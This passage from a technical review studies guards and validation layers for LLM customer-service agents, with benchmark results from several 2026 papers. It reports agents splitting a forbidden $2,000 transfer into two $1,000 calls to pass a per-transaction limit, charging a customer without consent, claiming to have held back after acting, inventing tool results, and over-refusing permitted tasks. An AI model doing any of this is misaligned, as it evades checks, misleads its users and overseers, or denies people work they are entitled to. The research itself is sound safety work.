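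Kamath and colleagues report that success rose slightly with enforcement, from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on retail. They count a task as a success only if the agent also followed the rules. When a guard turns a corrupt success into one that follows the rules, their score rises but the ordinary τ²-bench score stays the same. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to, although the models and benchmark versions also differ.

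### What a judge still flagged

Even with the guard and explanations, the language-model judge flagged 88 conversations (6.5%), down from 9.7% without the guard. The guard had allowed all 97 flagged calls in those 88 conversations.

| The judge's objection | Calls |
|---|---|
| No consent, although the guard had a confirmation on record | 38 |
| A condition that depends on facts the judge could not see | 22 |
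| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 14 |
| An unjustified transfer to a human | 11 |
| No consent, for an action that the guard lets through without it | 7 |
| Other | 5 |

At least 36 of these objections look like judge errors. In the second row, for example, the judge objected to 18 roaming activations without having the system's record that the customer's line was abroad. Fourteen of the objections are about order, which the benchmark's policy doesn't regulate.

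Nobody had written a rule for the transfers or the seven actions in the fifth row, so they point to real gaps. The audit also found no rules about collecting all the items before an exchange or about how much data a customer can add to a phone plan in total.

The 38 disputes over recorded consent are the hardest to settle. The judge may have misread the conversation, or the simulated confirmation screen may have recorded an agreement that the customer never gave. The audit found some faulty records, including one that omitted a limit the customer had set on the payment. In such cases the guard applies its rule correctly, but the record it relies on is wrong.

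The true residual rate is probably below 6.5%, but correcting only that figure for the judge's errors would exaggerate the guard's effect. The 9.7% rate without the guard presumably includes similar errors, and nobody audited those conversations in the same way. The judge was also the largest of the five models tested, so it graded some of its own conversations.

### Recovery and repair after a denial

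The recovery rates of 5.5% without explanations and 9.1% with them leave most denied actions unrecovered, but not every denied call had a valid version. *LEANGUARD* sorts the 1,613 policy denials by what would have fixed them:

| Fix | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool that the agent is allowed to use | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
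| The customer's approval | 185 |
| None, because the action was already done | 191 |
| None, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In the last two groups, the agent should stop trying. After a denial without an explanation, agents repeated the same call and were blocked again in 30% of cases, compared with 22% when they were given the reason.

With or without explanations, about three quarters of the recovered actions belonged to tasks that the agent went on to solve. When a conversation contained a denial but no recovery, the agent solved the task only about 35% of the time. Explanations therefore seem to help by producing more recoveries, although recovery may also be easier in easier tasks.

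For the 252 denials caused by argument values, Lean can search for a correction. It tries up to 32 small edits to the call and returns the first one that it can prove the rules allow. It found a correction for 88 of the denials, usually within 2 milliseconds. Of these corrections, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

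The search ran after the conversations had ended, so it didn't help any agent. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and it solved 16 of those tasks, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs would help agents solve tasks, though an agent that finds the repaired call may simply be doing better in general.

Most of the repairs also change where money comes from or goes to. In one of the corrupt successes described earlier, a certificate payment failed and the agent charged the customer's gift card without asking. An automatic repair would repeat that mistake unless the agent got a new confirmation first.

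### When every call passes

The missing rule about phone data shows how a breach can be spread over several calls. The telecom policy caps the amount of data an agent can add at 2 GB. A check that looks at each call separately would accept two calls that add 2 GB each, for a total of 4 GB.

An agent can also split an action on purpose. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example with a limit of $1,000 per transaction. A model without tools refused a request to transfer $2,000. When given a permissive tool, the same model announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice.

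The airline task in which the upgrade comes before the flight change shows that getting around a block in two steps isn't always wrong. A layer can't tell an acceptable workaround from a breach by the pattern of calls, so the policy has to state which totals or sequences it limits.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways every step can pass its own check while the whole process breaks the policy. The paper uses invented examples, mostly about insurance, and doesn't measure how often such breaches happen.

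A breach can spread over several calls when a value changes after it is checked. Suppose an insurer requires a risk score below 0.80 for automatic approval. An application scores 0.79 at the first step and passes. At the third step, another component adds a new risk that raises the score above 0.80. The application no longer qualifies for automatic approval, but nothing checks the score again. Similarly, suppose a manager must review any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes, but a later one adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000.

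The fix is to run the same check again on the final value, just before the system commits to the decision. A gate that looks up the current record before each write call already does this if the record contains the full total. Kurady and colleagues' argument that no single-step check can find these breaches applies only to checks that can't fetch data from other steps.

In the second type, nobody calculates the total. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second. Rechecking the last purchase wouldn't help, so someone has to add a rule that keeps a running sum. A guard with a log can enforce such a rule. *LEANGUARD* gives the example of an account that has used 60 of its 100 budgeted units, where a call to spend 70 more fails and a call to spend 40 passes. The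 sum is still wrong if the same customer appears under two accounts.

In the third type, several calls together take a decision away from the person who should make it. For example, an insurer requires escalation to a more senior person if an application has three or more material problems. The first component finds four. The second concludes that two addresses are the same property, a third removes a past loss as a duplicate, and a fourth classifies a difference in floor area as too small to matter. The component that decides on escalation receives a count of one and lets the application through. Any one of these corrections alone would have left three problems, and the application would still have been escalated.

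Fixing this means tracing the count back to the original evidence and recounting under the policy's own definition. But the example isn't a clear violation. If the addresses are the same property and the loss is a duplicate, only two problems remain before anyone makes a judgement call, and two don't require escalation. Kurady and colleagues say that correcting a plain error doesn't count as this kind of breach. A recount also needs someone to judge what is material, and a second language model may repeat the first one's judgement.

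In the fourth type, components lose evidence when they summarize. For example, an insurance application contains five warning signs, including a past loss that is under investigation and a pending lawsuit. One component drops a safety certificate because other data seems to cover it. The next drops the lawsuit and a gap in earlier coverage, and shortens "loss under investigation" to an amount. The human reviewer receives a file with only one of the five warning signs and accepts an application that the full file would have sent for further review.

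Each summary is faithful to the one before it, but small changes accumulate. Kurady and colleagues give the three hand-offs drift scores of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07, all within the allowed tolerance, while the last file differs from the original by 0.19. (The three scores add up to 0.21, but comparing the first and last files directly can give a smaller number.) Checking each summary more carefully against the previous one wouldn't solve this problem.

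The system therefore has to keep the original file and derive the decision from it again before acting. For a long file, that can take nearly as much work as doing the job without the summaries. Later checks cannot recover evidence that an earlier component has deleted.

### Rules about what must still happen

All of these checks compare a proposed call with what happened earlier in the session. A policy can also require something to happen later, such as checking that a payment went through before telling the customer. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) point out in *AgentLTL* that a guard can't determine that such a rule has been broken while the run continues, because the agent might still comply. Their system checks these rules after the run ends.

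In tests of seven models on artificial procedures with up to 50 calls, every model was weakest at putting the calls in the right order. In one setting, a guard blocked a wrong call with a warning but let it through if the agent sent it again. This improved compliance for five of the seven models. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations. Three models scored lower in this setting than with no guard, since an agent can't correct itself once the run is over.

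*PolicyGuide* tries to prevent breaches by guiding the agent through the policy step by step. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges lead to permitted next steps. After every customer message, a verifier model reads the conversation and follows the graph from the last recorded position. It stops at the first step the agent hasn't completed and sends the agent an instruction for the next step. Ordinary code stores the position for each request, so the verifier doesn't have to reconstruct it.

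A simple theorem motivates running so often. Even a perfect verifier can guarantee that a conversation follows the procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first to break the procedure. PolicyGuard doesn't meet this condition because it runs only before write calls. The new system doesn't fully meet it either, because the agent can make several calls between two customer messages.

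The gain should be largest where the policy prescribes an order of steps. By the paper's count, 27 of the 50 telecom requirements do so, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for retail. The results with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier fit that pattern:

| Domain | Measure | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Success per attempt | 64.0% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
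| Airline | pass^4 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Retail | Success per attempt | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.9% |
| Retail | pass^4 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Telecom | Success per attempt | 38.4% | 40.6% | 86.6% |
| Telecom | pass^4 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The guidance removed 78% of the failed attempts in telecom and about 5% in retail, where the reduction could be chance. The airline gain over no guard is statistically significant for pass^4, but the gain over PolicyGuard is not.

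The airline improvement also comes from different tasks than PolicyGuard's did. On tasks that require a change, workflow guidance lowered failures from 59 to 43, while PolicyGuard had barely reduced them. The guidance did slightly worse on refusals, with 2 failed attempts compared with none for PolicyGuard. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from telling the agent what to do next, which a check that only accepts or rejects calls can't do.

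The agent needs an outside verifier as well as the graph. On 40 telecom tasks, pass^4 was 0.25 with no help, 0.33 with the graph in the agent's own instructions, 0.35 with an outside verifier that had only the policy text, and 0.68 with the verifier and the graph together. On retail, an agent that had to follow the graph by itself did worse than one without it (0.35 compared with 0.58).

The guidance also reduced skipped lookups. On 40 retail tasks, 34.7% of the write calls in successful change tasks (59 of 170) were near misses, meaning that they lacked a required lookup. The rate was 47.3% (80 of 169) with PolicyGuard, about the same as with no guard. Calls from the same task tend to share the same mistake, so the difference is less certain than it would be if the calls were independent.

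Telecom needs a different measure because much of the work there consists of instructions to the customer. Two of the researchers independently listed the steps each task requires, in order, then agreed on a common list. In 160 attempts, the share that both solved the task and followed the procedure was 17.5% without a guard, 13.1% with PolicyGuard, and 56.2% with guidance. Even with guidance, 52 of the 142 attempts that solved the task broke the procedure.

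Part of the reason is that *PolicyGuide* mostly advises. It stops the first unauthorised write call after each customer message, but lets further write calls through until the customer sends another message. In a test that forced the agent to repeat a stopped call, all 182 repeats went through. The verifier also makes a conversation take more than five times as long and adds $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of each task.

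Of the 160 telecom attempts, 18 still failed. In ten of them, the verifier instructed the agent to transfer the customer to a human although the policy included a repair. In the other eight, the agent wrote that a transfer was necessary but never made the transfer call.

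## Permitted calls that are wrong or unwise, and calls never made

The eight telecom agents announced a transfer but never made it, so the validation layer had no call to check. Even a layer with complete and correct rules misses omissions like these. It also misses permitted calls whose arguments aren't what the user meant, and permitted actions that the agent had no good evidence for or should have put off.

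### What a check would need to know

In the case described earlier, the agent confused the customer's two Denver bookings and cancelled M4T9XB, the July business trip she wanted to keep. A check could catch this only with information about which trip she meant. The call contains a booking number, and the booking record shows a ticket she is allowed to cancel. Her words, "my Denver flight", fit both bookings, so a verifier that reads the conversation may not catch the error either. If she had mentioned June at any point, the verifier could detect the mismatch in dates.

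Suppose instead that she does want to give up the July trip, but only if the agent can get her onto an earlier flight that week. The agent cancels M4T9XB, then searches for earlier flights and finds them all full. Business tickets are always cancellable, so the policy allowed the call, but the agent should have searched first. To catch this error, a check would need the condition she set and whether the agent had established that it was met, and neither is in the call or the booking record. Requiring a flight search before every cancellation would delay customers who just want to stay at home.

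Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel her July trip and add a bag to another booking. The agent cancels the trip and ends the conversation without proposing a baggage call, so a rule about baggage calls never runs. Catching the missing bag requires a check that has a list of everything she asked for and runs when the agent treats the task as finished.

### One wrong argument

Gurram measured how much damage a mistaken argument does once it gets through. The test software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one important value with a wrong value of the same form, such as Manchester for London, another patient's number, or a date 180 days off. The agent received the result of the altered call and carried on. Because the swap came after the agent had written the call, it could detect the error only by noticing that the result was about the wrong thing.

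Each altered run has a partner in which the same model attempted the same task without the swap, so both sides of the comparison contain the same hard tasks and the same weak models. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, Gurram's validator found errors in 52.4% of the normal runs and 74.5% of the altered ones. In 286 pairs only the altered run was wrong, and in 47 only the normal one was:

(286 − 47) / 1,085 = 22.0 percentage points

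The 47 are a reminder that results also vary between identical runs. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is 18.4 to 25.5 points.

Many altered runs never executed a valid call. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and had none rejected, the error rate rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This increase better reflects the effect of executing a mistaken argument, but it is weaker as a causal estimate because Gurram selected these pairs by what happened in the altered run.

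Agents rarely recovered. In 157 of the 286 spoiled pairs, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. In another 48 it left out a required call, in 39 it refused, and in 27 it invented a result. The validator counts an uncorrected argument as an error regardless of the answer, but this rule explains little of the effect, because in 135 of the 157 cases the answer also contained values that the correct tool results didn't support.

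A panel of three language-model judges detected almost none of this. The error rate it measured on the same pairs rose by only 2.5 points, from 67.2% to 69.7%, which could be chance. The judges marked most answers wrong in both conditions, so few new errors could show up. Text matching showed an improvement of 3.2 points.

Two of the seven models showed no clear effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and was wrong about 95% of the time in both conditions. GPT-4o mini executed no call in 95 of its 175 altered runs, and many of the calls it wrote were invalid. A wrong argument does no harm if the call never runs, so this kind of test can make a model that barely uses its tools look robust.

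All seven models are older, and they ran in a single harness that didn't show them the tools' parameter schemas. The experiment also measures the harm per mistake, not how often agents make mistakes. Gurram suggests comparing each argument with the request, which would catch Manchester in place of London. In a replay, such a check separated altered runs from normal ones, but partly because the swap had replaced values the user had named. It would not help with M4T9XB if the customer never gave a booking number or a date.

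### Acting before the evidence is in

More recent models seldom choose the wrong target after they have looked everything up. Their more common fault is acting too soon, as Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, found with a benchmark of 656 invented cases from areas such as finance, healthcare and smart homes. Each case has a hidden list of facts that the agent must establish before it acts. If R(a) is the list for action a, then:

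a is supported if every fact in R(a) was established before a

A fact counts as established only if it comes from the task description or an earlier tool result and concerns the right entity in its current state. Suppose an agent has to refund charge C2, and charges C1 and C2 are both for $49.99. If the agent reads only C1, it hasn't established C2's amount, even though the number is right. In a chain of actions, a later call must also use the identifier that the earlier call returned. A program checks all this from the log, without a language model as judge.

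In 131 of the cases, the agent has to take exactly one action. In another 175 it should take none, but it must first look up enough to know why. Lin and colleagues ran each of five models in two harnesses, the model family's own and a shared one called Inspect, three times per case.

| Model and harness | One-action cases solved | Acted too early | Solved if it acted with full evidence | Stopped too early in no-action cases |
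|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 60.3% | 38.8% | 100% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 54.2% | 43.2% | 100% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 47.3% | 50.4% | 95.4% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DSH | 61.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 49.6% | 39.1% | 83.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 58.8% | 37.3% | 97.5% | 21.7% |
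| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 60.3% | 37.0% | 98.8% | 28.0% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 32.1% | 66.9% | 97.7% | 62.9% |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 31.3% | 46.3% | 93.2% | 49.1% |

The "acted too early" column covers only runs in which the agent tried to act. Agents also still pass wrong arguments. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol read that the bibliography to submit was `cites_filtered_v3` but then submitted `cset_filtered_61`.

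Rates of early action are far higher than the near-miss rates reported earlier, partly because the one-action cases require 6.5 specific lookups on average, and skipping any of them makes the action premature. Some cases also require the agent to use a particular source. In a four-step filing task, Claude Opus 5 carried the right identifiers through three steps but failed at the last because it hadn't read one particular legal rule. An agent that acts early may also choose the right action by luck, since every one-action case has one.

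Lin and colleagues therefore tested what agents do when evidence is missing. They took 43 one-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable. Three model and harness combinations still tried to act in 47% to 53% of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had queried the tool that should have held the record. In 22 of the cases, the researchers instead changed a field so that the action was no longer allowed. Agents then held back more often, but DeepSeek and GLM, in the shared harness, still submitted the action in about a quarter of the cases. These submissions are the most worrying errors because the evidence against acting was available.

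Warning agents that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. Oddly, they made far fewer attempts when the person asking claimed that the missing record had been checked and was fine. DeepSeek's attempts fell from 23 to 6 of 43, and GLM's from 20 to 10. The unsupported claim may have drawn attention to the missing record.

A layer could require agents to provide the evidence directly. In a supplementary study, Lin and colleagues made agents write down their open questions and cite a lookup for each answer before submitting an action. Ordinary code checked that the cited lookups existed, but not that they were sufficient. In the one-action cases, success rose from 52.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 58.8% to 78.6% for Qwen, each in its own harness. In workflows with branching dependencies, GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell from 64.4% to 32.6%. About 11% of its runs with the procedure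 didn't complete, which explains only part of the loss.

### Holding back, and holding back too often

An agent can also have good reason to stop and ask, or to refuse. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, one task is sound and the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent hold back. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero, and one that decides at random gets at most 25%.

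The pairs cover eight reasons for holding back. The last column averages the scores of 17 models.

| Reason | Example | Where the agent can see it | Both tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Send the patient's record", with no patient named | Request | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" | Request | 39% |
| Contradictory request | A nonstop flight with at least one stop | Request | 33% |
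| High stakes | Posting one's own salary to the company chat | Request | 36% |
| No suitable tool | A Slack message, with only email tools available | Tool list | 67% |
| Tool failure | The only tool for a step always returns an error | Tool results | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm, the calendar says 3 pm | Tool results | 28% |
| Risk found on the way | Files to delete carry a "do not delete" tag | Tool results | 55% |

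Few of these reasons appear in a call's arguments. A validation layer would need the original request to detect the first four and the earlier tool results to detect the last three.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They were no more careful when the task would change data, holding back correctly in 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of the others.

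Liu and colleagues sorted the runs in which the agent should have held back by what it did and what it told the user. In 59.9%, it held back and said so. In 17.8%, it made no critical call but didn't mention a problem, which counts as a failure because the user has nothing to act on. In 19.7%, it acted without comment. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), it acted and then presented itself as having held back. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

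A layer that paused the cancellation could have helped there, but only if it had compared the call with the rest of the request. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign was in a tool result, the agent had already seen the sign and carried on anyway, so more lookups alone wouldn't fix most of these cases.

Liu and colleagues tried to make three models more careful by adding a strict paragraph to the models' instructions, telling them to refuse or ask whenever a request was unclear, inconsistent or impossible.

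| Model | Strict paragraph | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back | Both | Held back wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yes | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
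| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 40.7% |

The paragraph helped the two models that had acted too readily. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and with the paragraph it did not act in two of every five tasks it should have carried out. These results are probably better than a company could expect, because the researchers wrote the paragraph with the eight reasons in mind.

Signal detection theory separates caution from judgement. Let H be the share of tasks calling for restraint in which the agent holds back, and F the share of sound tasks in which it does so. With z as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function:

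d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A higher d′ means the agent better distinguishes the two kinds of task. If an agent only becomes more cautious, H and F rise together and d′ barely changes. This happened with Claude Opus 4.7, whose d′ went from 1.73 to 1.77. Gemini 3 Flash's d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90, so the paragraph also improved its judgement. The same measure would suit a validation layer.

The benchmark gives the agent only one message from the user, so a needless question ends the task and counts as a failure. In a real conversation, the customer would only have to send one more reply. The 40.7% therefore overstates the harm caution does when an agent asks a question, but not when it refuses outright.

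### Omissions and invented results

Agents can fail by doing too much or too little, and a change that reduces one fault can increase the other. In Lin and colleagues' one-action cases, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of runs in its own harness and took no action in 1%. In the shared harness, it acted too early in 29% and took no action in 37%. The overall failure rate was almost the same (68% and 69%), but counting only premature calls would have made the shared harness look much better.

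In the multi-action cases, 10% to 33% of runs, depending on the configuration, executed at least one action but didn't complete the workflow correctly. For instance, a customer might get the refund but never receive the notice that goes with it.

An agent can also hide a missing call by making up its result. Gurram used a rule to flag runs in which the agent got no tool output but reported something only a tool could have provided, such as a temperature or a booking. The share of flagged runs ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-8B. These shares are lower bounds because the rule missed about a third of the runs that a language-model judge flagged. The judge also flagged 96% of the runs that the rule flagged.

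The harness caused most of this. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and when both were present it accepted the answer and never ran the call. Gurram had full logs for 469 altered runs in which no tool call ran, and this happened in 462 of them. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for calls. A developer could prevent much of the problem by stopping the model's output after each call, or by rejecting any answer that follows a call that hasn't run.

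The cause isn't always the harness. Liu and colleagues removed the tool for checking supplies from a disaster-relief task, and Gemini 3 Flash made up results without calling any tool.

A layer that examines proposed calls can't detect a missing call, because it has nothing to examine. Gurram's runtime monitor also misses it, because there are no tool results to compare with the answer. The check has to run when the agent tries to finish, preferably before its last message goes out, so that the agent can still make the call.

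The simplest end-of-task check compares the agent's claims with the log. If the agent reports a cancelled booking, the log must contain a successful cancellation of that booking, and if it quotes a fare, a tool must have returned one. This check would also catch many of the false successes that Advani counted, but it needs a way to find claims in free text.

That comparison won't find the forgotten bag if the agent never mentions bags. To find it, the check has to extract each request from the conversation and look for a matching call, a refusal or an explanation. A language model can extract the requests, but it may miss the same one the agent missed. Fixed duties are easier to check. If the policy requires a notice after a refund, code can look for the notice in the log, much as Elkoussy and Perez check such rules after a run.

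Final-state scoring detects a missing write call in a test, but a company has no reference data to score a live conversation against. An end-of-task check also cannot undo a payment that went out too early.

### Can anyone score an unwise action?

An action can be permitted and still be a bad bet. Let p be the chance that it is wrong, given what the agent knows or could easily look up. Let L be the loss if it is wrong, and w the cost of waiting or asking. The action is unwise if:

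p × L > w

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the customer means her other Denver trip, and replacing a wrongly cancelled ticket would cost $900. The expected loss from cancelling without asking is $45, which is enough to justify asking her which trip she means. At an airline that could restore the booking for $10, the expected loss would be 50 cents, so the same call on the same evidence could be sensible, because the question might not be worth her time.

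Annotators agree quite well about the evidence. Lin and colleagues had two people independently judge whether the facts established so far supported the action in 120 cases, and the two agreed on 95.8% of them. They agreed less often (86.7%) on whether the agent had established each individual fact. In *AgentAbstain*, three annotators judged whether 100 task pairs were well designed, including whether there was a genuine reason to hold back. All three gave the same verdict on 89 pairs, and agreement was lower for categories such as ambiguous requests.

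These figures are encouraging, but both teams built their cases around a list of requirements or a planted defect, so the cases are clearer than most real requests. Most of the annotators also belonged to the research teams, though Liu and colleagues later had three outsiders rate 40 other pairs, and the outsiders agreed on 39. Annotators can also agree and still be wrong, as Gurram's did when they shared the same poor references.

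Some of the planted defects are debatable. In one pair, the user asks the agent to copy a file and then permanently delete everything in the folder. Liu and colleagues expect the agent to refuse the deletion or ask for confirmation, but a user who wrote that instruction may well have meant it. They acknowledge that their definitions describe a reasonable default and that a company's policy could define the defects differently.

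Neither benchmark measures L. *AgentAbstain* treats every write call as critical in tasks that change data. Its score therefore counts wrongly saving an email draft the same as the simulated $5,000,000 bank transfer that three models attempted, which failed only because the account didn't hold enough money. A company could label each tool with its largest plausible loss and whether staff can reverse its effects, then report unsupported actions separately for each label.

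An agent can also stop too late. In *Agentic Abstention*, Luo, Wen and Wang distinguish agents that stop as soon as they can tell a task is impossible from those that stop after needless calls or never stop. If one of those needless calls makes an irreversible payment, stopping after it can be as bad as not stopping.

Models may not weigh losses this way. In question-answering tests, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found almost no effect on whether models answered or abstained. If the same holds for tool calls, telling an agent that an action is irreversible will do little to change whether it makes the call, and the software around the agent has to account for the losses instead.

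People are an imperfect standard too. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 126 people on questions that sometimes lacked necessary information. They recognised when to abstain more often than chance, but were better at recognising when to answer. Liu and colleagues have not yet measured how people perform on their tasks, so some of the gap between 59.5% and a perfect score may come from requests that careful people would also handle differently.
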